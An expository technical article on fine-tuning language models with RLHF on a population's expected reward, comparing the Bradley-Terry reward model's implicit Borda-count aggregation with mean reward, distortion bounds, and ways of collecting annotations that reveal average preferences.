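# Fine-tuning a language model on the expected reward of a population

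## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with one reward and with an average reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but fluent text can still be unhelpful, false or offensive, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. People find it much easier to pick which of two answers they prefer. RLHF collects many thousands of these choices, fits a scoring function to them, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

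Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses one reward function for everybody. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this assumes annotators are interchangeable and any disagreement between them is noise around a common truth. That is a fair approximation for questions with a factual answer, but a poor one for jokes, politics or personal advice, where people disagree because they want different things. The alternative is to estimate how a whole population would judge each answer, keeping their disagreements, and to train the language model on the mean of those judgements. This changes the quantity that training maximises but leaves most of the method the same.

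### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, written π, because that is the reinforcement learning term for anything that chooses actions. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the same model before reinforcement learning begins, usually after supervised training on human-written answers.

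In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues worked out much of the method for training language models on human feedback. They sampled four continuations of a text from a version of GPT-2 and asked paid labelers to pick the best. In early trials they had asked for absolute scores, but people struggled to give fine-grained numbers consistently. Later pipelines mostly reduce the judgements to pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked responses for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

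Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma", and another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. A record in the training data contains only a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

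The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to a hidden reward r(x,y):

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The *reward model* r_φ is a language model whose last layer gives a single number in place of a next word. Its parameters φ come from minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the set of comparisons C:

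$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{C}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the reward model gives both responses the same score, 0.05 when it scores the preferred response 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores the preferred response 3 lower. Comparisons in which the model scores the rejected response much higher therefore have the most influence on gradient descent.

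The loss depends only on differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward model so that answers written by its own labelers scored 0 on average.

### From a reward to a policy

Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the annotators. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, state the standard objective compactly, with D for the distribution of prompts:

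$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the mean of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy and grows as the two part. The coefficient β sets the price. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy pays about 2.3β. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues put β⁻¹ in this place, so a larger β in their formulas means a weaker penalty.)

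In practice, training runs in a loop. The policy generates a response to a sampled prompt, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the KL term from the score. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make responses with higher totals more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep some randomness in the policy's output and to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent, because they had asked labelers only about style. The penalty's strength also affects how much the choice of reward matters. Halpern and colleagues point out that with a weak penalty, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability from one response to another. A slight distortion in how the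 reward combines people's opinions can then become a large one in the policy's behaviour.

### One reward function per person

The reward r(x,y) depends on a prompt and a response, but not on the person who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity a case of *hidden context*, because it affects the label but is not given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

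Annotators in real projects disagree often enough for this to matter. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons received only one contractor's label because of cost, so it is hard to tell which comparisons labelers would disagree on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, cautions that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mostly affects a minority group.

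To put the person back in, give each member u of the population U a reward function of their own, r(x,y;u). The *expected reward* of a response is the mean over people:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\big[r(x,y;u)\big] = \sum_k p_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The sum on the right applies when the population falls into *user types*, groups whose members share a reward function r_k, with p_k the share of people in group k. Substituting the mean for the single reward gives the new objective:

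$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\big[r(x,y;u)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, write the objective in essentially this form and conclude that the mean r̄ is a sufficient statistic for tuning the policy, meaning that no other information about the population is needed once r̄ is known for every response. The method takes little extra work, because the PPO loop runs as before with r̄ as the reward. Two populations with the same mean reward for every response also produce the same policy, even if their members' preferences differ.

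Aouad and colleagues justify using the mean, rather than the median or the score of the unhappiest person, by appealing to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society both satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. They add that the theorem concerns utilities over lotteries while theirs are over fixed outcomes, so it fits their case only loosely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a more direct argument from Shirali and colleagues, who study when the best single policy for a mixed population is the one that maximises average reward over user types. Finding that policy may require information that developers often lack, such as who gave which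 label.

Averaging rewards across people also requires a common unit. Doubling one person's rewards doubles that person's influence, although adding a constant to them is harmless because it raises every response to a prompt equally. If each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, the consistency of their choices sets the unit. A reward gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, so consistent annotators have large gaps between rewards and those who waver have small ones. When annotators give raw ratings instead, they may not use the scale in the same way, as *PEBS* (2026), a workshop paper on calibrating reward models, notes for a 0–100 scale. Averaging such ratings gives extra weight to people who favour the ends of the scale.

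Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. In general, then, the fitted reward is not the average reward r̄.

### Averages over responses, over people and over model error

The word "expected" causes trouble here, because three different things can vary.

The policy can give many responses to the same prompt, and 𝔼 with the subscript y∼π averages the reward over them. Standard RLHF has always included this average, which Ziegler and colleagues call the "expected reward". Training changes the average by changing which responses are likely.

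People value the same response differently, and r̄(x,y) is the mean reward that the population assigns to response y given prompt x. Training the policy changes how often it produces a response, but not the response's average reward.

Finally, the reward model may be wrong because, as *RewardUQ* (2026) emphasises, it learned from a finite dataset. A standard reward model gives a single number with no sign of how reliable it is. Hahami and colleagues therefore treat the reward of a response as a random quantity, estimated for example with an ensemble of separately trained reward models. They compare rules for combining the ensemble's outputs into one score, including the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

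A spread of rewards across people looks the same as a spread across reward models, since each is a distribution of rewards for one response. In an example from Hahami and colleagues, eight of ten reward models score a suspect response highly and two flag it. Some of those models are wrong, and more labels would help to find out which. If ten people split eight to two, perhaps none of them is wrong, and more labels would only measure the split more precisely. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, uses the statistical terms *aleatoric* for ambiguity in the human data and *epistemic* for the reward model's own uncertainty.

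The distinction between an ensemble and a population doesn't affect the objective when all the rewards are simply averaged, because the averages can be taken in any order. It matters when a variance is subtracted. Subtracting the variance across an ensemble guards against a policy that exploits errors in the reward model, while subtracting it across a population penalizes whatever people disagree about, which is a moral position and needs a moral defence. People often disagree enough for this penalty to matter. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets with repeated annotations and finds that the judgements often form clusters or opposed camps, rather than the single peak that small errors around a mean would produce.

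### The Distributional Preference Reward Model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, built a pipeline around the average over people. Its main component, the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), predicts what share of a population would put a response in each of six categories, each with a fixed score. Annotators choose a category for one response at a time, so the method returns to absolute judgements, though much coarser ones than those Ziegler's labelers found difficult. For lack of real crowd data, the annotators were mostly a commercial language model playing various personas.

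| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1 |
| Neutral and harmless | 0.5 |
| Unhelpful and harmless | −1 |
| Helpful and harmful | −1 |
| Neutral and harmful | −1.5 |
| Unhelpful and harmful | −3 |

A "neutral" response has the necessary information but adds little value. Li and colleagues define a "harmful" response as one with incorrect or misleading information that could cause confusion or worse, which is closer to "wrong" than to the everyday meaning of "harmful".

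If μ_i(x,y) is the predicted share of people who choose category i, and s_i is the score of that category, the reward for the policy is

$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \mu_i(x,y)\, s_i$$

From there the pipeline is the standard one, with a KL penalty and PPO.

A mean requires a common unit, which here comes from the scores that the table's designers chose. One person who finds a response unhelpful and harmful cancels out three who find it helpful and harmless. Harm lowers the score by 2 points at every level of helpfulness, although "harmful" scores −3 where the same paper lists the labels singly. A harmless response that helps nobody gets the same score, −1, as a helpful response that misleads, so the reward loses some information before any averaging over people.

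The averaging itself loses more information. For example, two responses to the same prompt can both have an average reward of 0.6. Response A gets a 1 from 90% of people and a −3 from the other 10%, while response B gets a 1 from 20% and a 0.5 from the other 80%. A might be confident medical advice that suits most readers but badly misleads a tenth of them, and B a cautious answer that tells everyone to see a doctor.

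$$\bar r(A) = 0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-3) = 0.6$$

$$\bar r(B) = 0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The standard deviation of the ratings is 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, but neither figure enters the objective. Both responses get the same training signal, so at the optimum the tuned policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of the probability of A to that of B.

The tie depends on the score of −3 at the bottom of the table. If that score were −2, A would have an expected reward of 0.7 and training would favour A; if it were −4, A would have 0.5 and training would favour B. With the score at −3, every percentage point of the population that moves from the top category to the bottom one lowers A's expected reward by 0.04.

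## What a standard reward model already averages

Standard RLHF also has to combine people's preferences. When annotators disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices settles each disagreement by an implicit rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified this rule as Borda count, which is also used in elections. Training on the mean reward r̄ therefore replaces an average of votes with an average of rewards.

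### The Borda count theorem

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a random member of the population prefers y to y′, and q(y′) for the probability that y′ turns up as the alternative in a comparison. The Borda count of y is its average win rate:

$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} q(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

By convention, a response wins half of its comparisons with itself. The scores r̂ that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss then rank responses by their Borda counts B, so r̂(y) > r̂(y′) exactly when B(y) > B(y′).

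Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, and this condition works out as

$$B(y) = \sum_{z} q(z)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the actual win rate of y, and the right side is the win rate that the scores predict. The right side increases with r̂(y) and is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The proof uses only win rates, so two populations with the same win rates get the same reward model, even if one population's members feel more strongly. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

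The theorem that the standard loss ranks responses by Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response its own score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, so the result can fail badly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and co-workers that a linear reward model can score one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The ranking can also change when developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, as some do. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule.

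### Percentiles in place of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive an identity that makes Borda count easy to compare with the mean:

$$\bar r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[r(y;u)\big], \qquad B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[F_u(r(y;u))\big]$$

F_u is a cumulative distribution function. For any value t, F_u(t) is the share of possible responses whose reward for person u is below t, with ties counted as half. F_u(r(y;u)) is therefore the percentile of y in that person's ranking. A person's favourite response gets the same percentile whether its reward is 10 or 1,000.

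The identity assumes that people always choose the response they value more, and that every response is equally likely to be the alternative. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a smoother curve replaces F_u, but it still runs from 0 to 1.

In an example from the same paper, the population splits into three groups, who value responses a, b and c as follows.

| Share of people | a | b | c |
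|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Mean reward** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A person's favourite of three responses has percentile 5/6, their second choice 1/2 and their last choice 1/6. Response a is the favourite of 60% of people and the last choice of the other 40%, so its Borda count is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.57. Response b is the favourite of 30% and the second choice of the other 70%, so its Borda count is 0.60.

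Majority rule would put a first in this example, because a majority prefers a to b and a majority prefers a to c. The Borda count puts b first because b beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who love a pretended to prefer c to b, the Borda count of b would fall to 0.40 and a would come first.

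If a person's rewards follow a roughly normal distribution, F_u is S-shaped, so very high and very low rewards count for less than they do in the mean. This can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as selecting compromises that no group strongly opposes, though its critics say the compromises it selects are bland.

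Let ε(y) = r(y;u) − r̄(y) be the amount by which a random person's reward for y differs from the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and the mean reward rank responses in the same order if these deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, provided that small differences between them can occur. Random annotator errors might meet this condition, but stable tastes usually would not, because a reader who likes one long summary more than most people do will probably like the next long one too. People also disagree far more about some responses than others, so the deviations are not identically distributed.

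A small experiment in the paper deliberately breaks the condition. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values it at a. At 0.8 and above, its value is 2a in half the comparisons and zero in the other half. Its mean value is therefore always a, so the best alternative is 1. But 1 has a Borda count of only 0.55, compared with 0.90 for an alternative just below 0.8. The utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues learned with the standard loss closely followed the Borda counts and departed from the mean.

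### The Pell Grant and the length of a summary

The college-admissions chatbot breaks the condition too, since students disagree about hearing of the Pell Grant much more than about leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the customers might be high-income. Suppose, for illustration, that a mention of the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one, compared with no mention. The mean reward favours the mention:

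$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.2$$

If all the students choose what they prefer, the mention wins 20% of its comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower. Raising the benefit to low-income students from 10 to 1,000 would increase the mean advantage to 199.2 but leave the win rate at 20%.

Noisy choices carry some information about strength, but not enough to rescue the mention. Under the Bradley-Terry model its win rate is

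$$0.2\,\sigma(10) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) = 0.2 \times 1.00 + 0.8 \times 0.27 = 0.415$$

One person with a reward gap of 1.2 would choose the mention 77% of the time. The low-income students' gap of 10 can't push their win rate above 100%, so the win rate doesn't reflect most of that gap.

The same flattening can rank first a response that almost nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a summarisation example with three equally common user types. Type A wants long summaries, type B wants short ones, and type C slightly prefers a medium length.

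| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean reward** | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| **Borda count** | 0.4989 | 0.5021 | 0.4989 |

The Borda counts come from the win rates of Bradley-Terry annotators. Against a short summary, the medium one leads by 1 for types A and C and trails by 3 for type B:

$$P(\text{medium} \succ \text{short}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(1) + \sigma(-3) + \sigma(1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[0.731 + 0.047 + 0.731] = 0.5032$$

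Its win rate against a long summary is the same by symmetry, and short against long is an even split. If all three lengths are equally likely as alternatives, then

$$B(\text{medium}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[0.5 + 0.5032 + 0.5032] = 0.5021$$

$$B(\text{short}) = B(\text{long}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[0.5 + 0.4968 + 0.5] = 0.4989$$

The medium summary's overall win rate is 0.32 of a percentage point above an even split, even though type B's loss of 3 in reward outweighs the two gains of 1. The loss puts the win rate within type B 45 points below an even split, while each gain puts the win rate within its type 23 points above.

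The margin is so thin that the medium summary would lose first place if type C valued it at 0.95 instead of 1. The change in the gaps matters more than the change in order. The mean reward puts the medium summary 0.33 below the others, while the fitted reward puts it 0.013 above. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, training on the mean reward would make a medium summary about 28 times less likely relative to a short one than it was under the reference policy, while training on the fitted reward would make it 14% more likely. Majority labels would be much worse, because they would record each 50.3% win as unanimous.

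Shirali and colleagues find the same pattern in trained policies. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and, in theory, also follows Borda count. Their simulated task had 40 possible responses and three user types whose favourites lay ten places apart. The DPO policy favoured responses in the middle, whereas the best policy for the mean reward favoured those near the two outer favourites.

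### Dependence on the alternatives in the data

A response's Borda count depends, through q, on which other responses exist, while its mean reward does not. If everyone had the same reward function, this dependence wouldn't affect the ranking, because a better response would win more often against every opponent. When people's reward functions differ, one response can do better than another against some opponents and worse against others, and their order then depends on how often each opponent appears.

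In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a small change in the mix of responses changes which one has the highest Borda count. Half the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the means are 4.5, 5 and 4. The second response narrowly beats the first when annotators compare the two directly. Against the third, the first response wins 57% of the time and the second 52%. If the first two are equally common in the data and the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, the second response has the highest Borda count. At 4%, the first does, despite its lower mean. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimated win rates more precise but wouldn't change this result.

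How consistently annotators choose can also reverse the order. When all three responses are equally common, the first ranks highest. If every reward gap has half as much effect on people's choices, making them more random, the second ranks highest instead. The smaller gaps keep choices on the straighter part of the logistic curve, where votes are closer to proportional to rewards.

Language models make the sampling problem more likely because they produce many wordings of the same answer. Suppose the data contain 20 paraphrases each of the first two answers and one version of the third. The second answer then ranks highest, but adding one paraphrase of the third moves the first above it, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to answers that are close to many others. This makes the learned rewards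 stable when near-duplicates are added, but developers have to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test how often this happens with real disagreements. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated a reward for each option in each group of respondents. They then searched for ways of sampling the options that would change the Borda ranking while keeping every option in the data. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, the ranking could change in 306 (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%). In half the cases where a change was possible, it took a shift from equal sampling of less than 0.23 in total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move. With four options at 25% each, for example, raising one to 48% and cutting another to 2% is a shift of 0.23.

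One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, Borda count put the third of the four options first, although each political group ranked it second or third. The average reward put "not at all likely" first. A shift of 0.2 in the sampling was enough to change the Borda winner.

These results concern survey options and broad groups, and Shirali and colleagues inferred the rewards from a choice model, so the percentages don't transfer directly to chatbot answers. Four in five rankings stayed the same under every change to the sampling. But in a preference dataset, changing the model that writes the candidate answers could easily move 0.23 of the probability.

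### How much average utility a method can lose

Reversals like these could reduce average utility a lot or very little. To bound the loss, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that a method's policy achieves. The method's *distortion* is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, and one with a distortion of 2 could achieve only half of it.

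They assume that each person's utilities v lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness η:

$$P(\text{person prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,[v(y) - v(y')]\big)$$

(Gölz and colleagues write β for η, which would clash with the KL coefficient.) Each result covers one prompt with a finite set of responses and unlimited comparisons. In the basic model, the two responses in a pair are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The bounds depend on how much the logistic curve bends between 0 and η, which the following ratio measures:

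$$\kappa = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

It is close to 1 when η is small and close to η/2 when η is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | at most κ²; at least about η for large η | can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | κ | κ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least κ | at least κ |

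With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues compare each method only with policies that stay within the same distance of the reference policy.

Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward. It treats training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often people prefer its responses to the other's, and the solution is a policy that no permitted opponent beats on average. This policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the best average utility. Because win rates are only roughly proportional to utilities, converting this guarantee into one about average utility loses a factor of up to κ. The argument for Borda count uses the same approximation twice, which gives κ².

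Suppose people choose their least-liked response over their favourite 1% of the time. Then η is about 4.6 and κ is 2.34, so Nash learning is guaranteed to reach at least 43% of the achievable average utility. For standard RLHF without a KL limit, κ² is 5.5 and the guarantee is only 18%.

No method can do better than κ from one comparison per person, because even unlimited anonymous comparisons do not determine the average. For example, at the same η, 2.3% of people might get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer, while everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. Every pair of answers then splits 50:50, although the average utility of a is 2.34 times that of any other answer.

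The exponential result for standard RLHF depends on a more unusual case. One answer, c, dominates the comparison data, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Most people like c best and get a little utility from a, while a tiny minority care only about b. Since nearly all the data compare a or b with c, the minority's votes for b can raise its score above a's. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so training puts nearly all the probability on b, which has an exponentially smaller average utility than a.

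This result depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same, so developers who sample their comparison pairs from the reference policy need not assume that it is as bad as this result. But if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion of standard RLHF has no upper bound. They see a related risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same model to users' votes and samples new and highly ranked systems more often.

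Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't maximise the mean. With only two responses it follows the majority, so it would drop the Pell Grant too. The medium-length summary narrowly beats both of its rivals, so without a KL limit Nash learning would produce only that summary. The distortion ratio also needs a meaningful zero for utility, which comparisons can't supply. If everyone's utilities started at 0.5 instead of 0, the same mistakes would produce much smaller ratios.

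### A common scale for different people

All these objections to Borda count depend on treating one person's utility of 1 as worth the same as another's. Earlier work on distortion often rescaled utilities so that each person's favourite response counts as 1 and their least liked as 0. With that normalisation, type A's rewards for short, medium and long summaries become 0, 0.25 and 1, type B's become 1, 0.25 and 0, and type C's stay at 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary now has the highest mean, 0.5 against 0.33. In the Pell Grant case, every student's gap becomes 1, so the average follows the majority. Borda count therefore gets these two cases wrong only if type C and the high-income students really do care less than the others.

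Shirali and colleagues give each user type a Bradley-Terry reward, whose scale depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose two annotators both prefer concise answers, but one picks them 95% of the time and the other 73%. Their reward gaps are 3 and 1, so the first annotator has three times as much influence on the mean. At 99.9% the gap would be 6.9. An annotator who always followed a trivial rule, such as choosing the answer with British spelling, would have no finite gap and could outweigh everyone else.

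People can label consistently for reasons that have little to do with how much they care, such as having more time, knowing the subject better or following a simple habit. Someone who cares deeply but labels in a hurry will look nearly indifferent. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the same η for everyone, so two people with equal utility gaps are equally consistent. If that assumption is false, the estimated rewards mix strength of preference with consistency, and comparisons alone can't separate them.

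Borda count also gives decisive people more weight, but nobody can move the win rate more than 50 points from an even split. The annotator who chooses concise answers 95% of the time moves it 45 points, and the one at 73% moves it 23 points, a ratio of about two to one instead of three to one. The percentile identity shows that Borda count has its own common scale, on which every person's favourite among the sampled responses counts equally. That scale requires no judgement about how strongly anyone feels, but it changes with the sample. The Distributional Preference Reward Model's fixed scores depend on neither the sample nor the annotators' consistency.

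Shirali and colleagues prefer the mean, partly because they find that only weighted averages of rewards give a well-defined target. They concede that in some cases people may not have a reward function, and that the objective may then have to use choice probabilities instead. A response's win rate could then be the goal itself, and ranking by Borda count would not be a mistake.

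## Collecting judgements from which the average can be learned

Standard RLHF collects anonymous pairwise comparisons, which do not contain enough information to rank responses by expected reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for annotators who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to annotators whose choice probabilities follow any continuous curve, including that of the Bradley-Terry model. Both results hold however many comparisons a developer collects, so training on the expected reward requires asking annotators for something else.

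### Two populations with identical comparisons

Suppose that a prompt has two responses, one plain and one with a joke in it. In a divided population, with rewards taken from an example by Shirali and colleagues, everyone values the plain response at 0.5. Nine in ten people value the joke at 1, but the other tenth find it offensive and value it at −10. In a united population, everyone values the joke 0.242 above the plain response. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the joke has the same win rate in both:

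$$\text{divided: } 0.9\,\sigma(0.5) + 0.1\,\sigma(-10.5) = 0.560 \qquad\quad \text{united: } \sigma(0.242) = 0.560$$

The joke's mean advantage has opposite signs:

$$\text{divided: } 0.9\times 0.5 + 0.1\times(-10.5) = -0.60 \qquad\quad \text{united: } +0.242$$

If each person gives one label, each label in either dataset favours the joke with probability 0.56. More labels would give a more precise estimate of that probability, but they wouldn't show which population produced them. This matters because, with a KL coefficient β of 0.1, training on the divided population's mean reward should make the joke about 400 times less likely relative to the plain response, while training on the united population's should make it 11 times more likely.

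Shirali and colleagues prove the general result by adding indifferent people to the population. If everyone's rewards are multiplied by 100, and people who are indifferent between all the responses are added until the original members make up 1% of the total, every mean reward stays the same. But 99% of the labels are then coin flips, so each win rate is within half a percentage point of 50%. A larger multiplier brings the win rates closer to 50%. So for any number of comparisons the developer chooses, some population with the same mean rewards would produce data that look like pure chance.

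### What else annotators can provide

The divided and united populations become distinguishable once annotators provide a little more.

| Evidence | Divided | United |
|---|---|---|
| Joke wins a comparison | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Same person picks the joke in two independent comparisons | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Joke's mean rating minus the plain response's | −0.60 | +0.24 |

**Ratings on a shared scale.** Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people can report their reward for a response as a number on a shared scale, least-squares regression on these ratings converges to the expected reward. This is because the mean of a set of ratings is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. One rating per person is enough, and the ratings can be anonymous. They also show the whole distribution of opinion.

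The average can be learned from ratings only if everybody uses the scale in the same way and the scale is long enough. The Distributional Preference Reward Model's scale stops at −3. If the offended tenth can rate the joke no lower than −3, the joke's mean rating is 0.6, which is higher than the plain response's 0.5, even though its mean reward in the divided population is −0.1. A floor on the scale limits how much a minority's strong objection can count, much as a vote does.

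**Two comparisons from the same person.** Shirali and colleagues show that developers can learn something about the spread of rewards just by recording which labels came from the same annotator. In the divided population, someone who has picked the joke once is more likely to pick it again, because they probably belong to the majority that likes it. The amount of repetition reveals how much the probability of choosing the joke varies between people. Dividing that variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate for the reward gap Δ:

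$$\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_u[\sigma(\Delta)]}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

An annotator's two comparisons can concern different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. A model trained on many of these linked pairs predicts how one person would answer a repeated question. Annotators can also remain pseudonymous, since the method does not use their age, country or politics.

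This makes linked comparisons easy to collect, but they recover the mean only approximately. The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line near the average gap, and at a gap of −10.5 the curve is nearly flat. For the joke, the formula gives a variance of 0.67, even with the true mean gap of −0.60 in the denominator. The actual variance is 10.9. From the linked data, we could tell that people disagree about the joke, but we would badly underestimate how strongly the minority feels. The approximation should work much better when reward gaps are small.

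**A label from every user type.** Suppose that one person of each type compares the same two responses, y and y′. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person of type u chooses y are e raised to the power of their reward gap Δ_u. Independent odds multiply, so the cases in which everyone agrees reveal the sum of the gaps:

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } y')} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

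If the types are equally common, the mean gap between two responses is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the rates at which all types choose each one, divided by the number of types. In the summarisation example, the medium-length summary narrowly beat the short one in pooled comparisons, but all three types agree on the medium summary 2.5% of the time and on the short one 6.9% of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is −1, so the correct gap is a third of that, −1/3.

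The formula doesn't use the other 91% of cases, which contain some disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, methods that train the policy directly on such labels can't avoid this waste, because any loss that reaches the right policy in the limit has to ignore every case with disagreement. At this rate of agreement, a developer would pay for about 32 labels to get one usable case. In their experiment on chatbot responses, they simulated three types with different tastes in length and redrew the labels until all three agreed. The resulting reward model ranked 93.9% of test pairs in line with the true average, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. The comparison leaves out the method's main cost, the discarded labels, because a simulation can redraw labels for free. Developers also have to know the types before they collect any labels.

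With enough labels to fit a reward for each person or type, developers can train a separate reward model for each and average the models' outputs. This method uses all the labels, including the disagreements. Shirali and colleagues recommend it as the practical option when developers can identify the types, though it requires training and storing several models.

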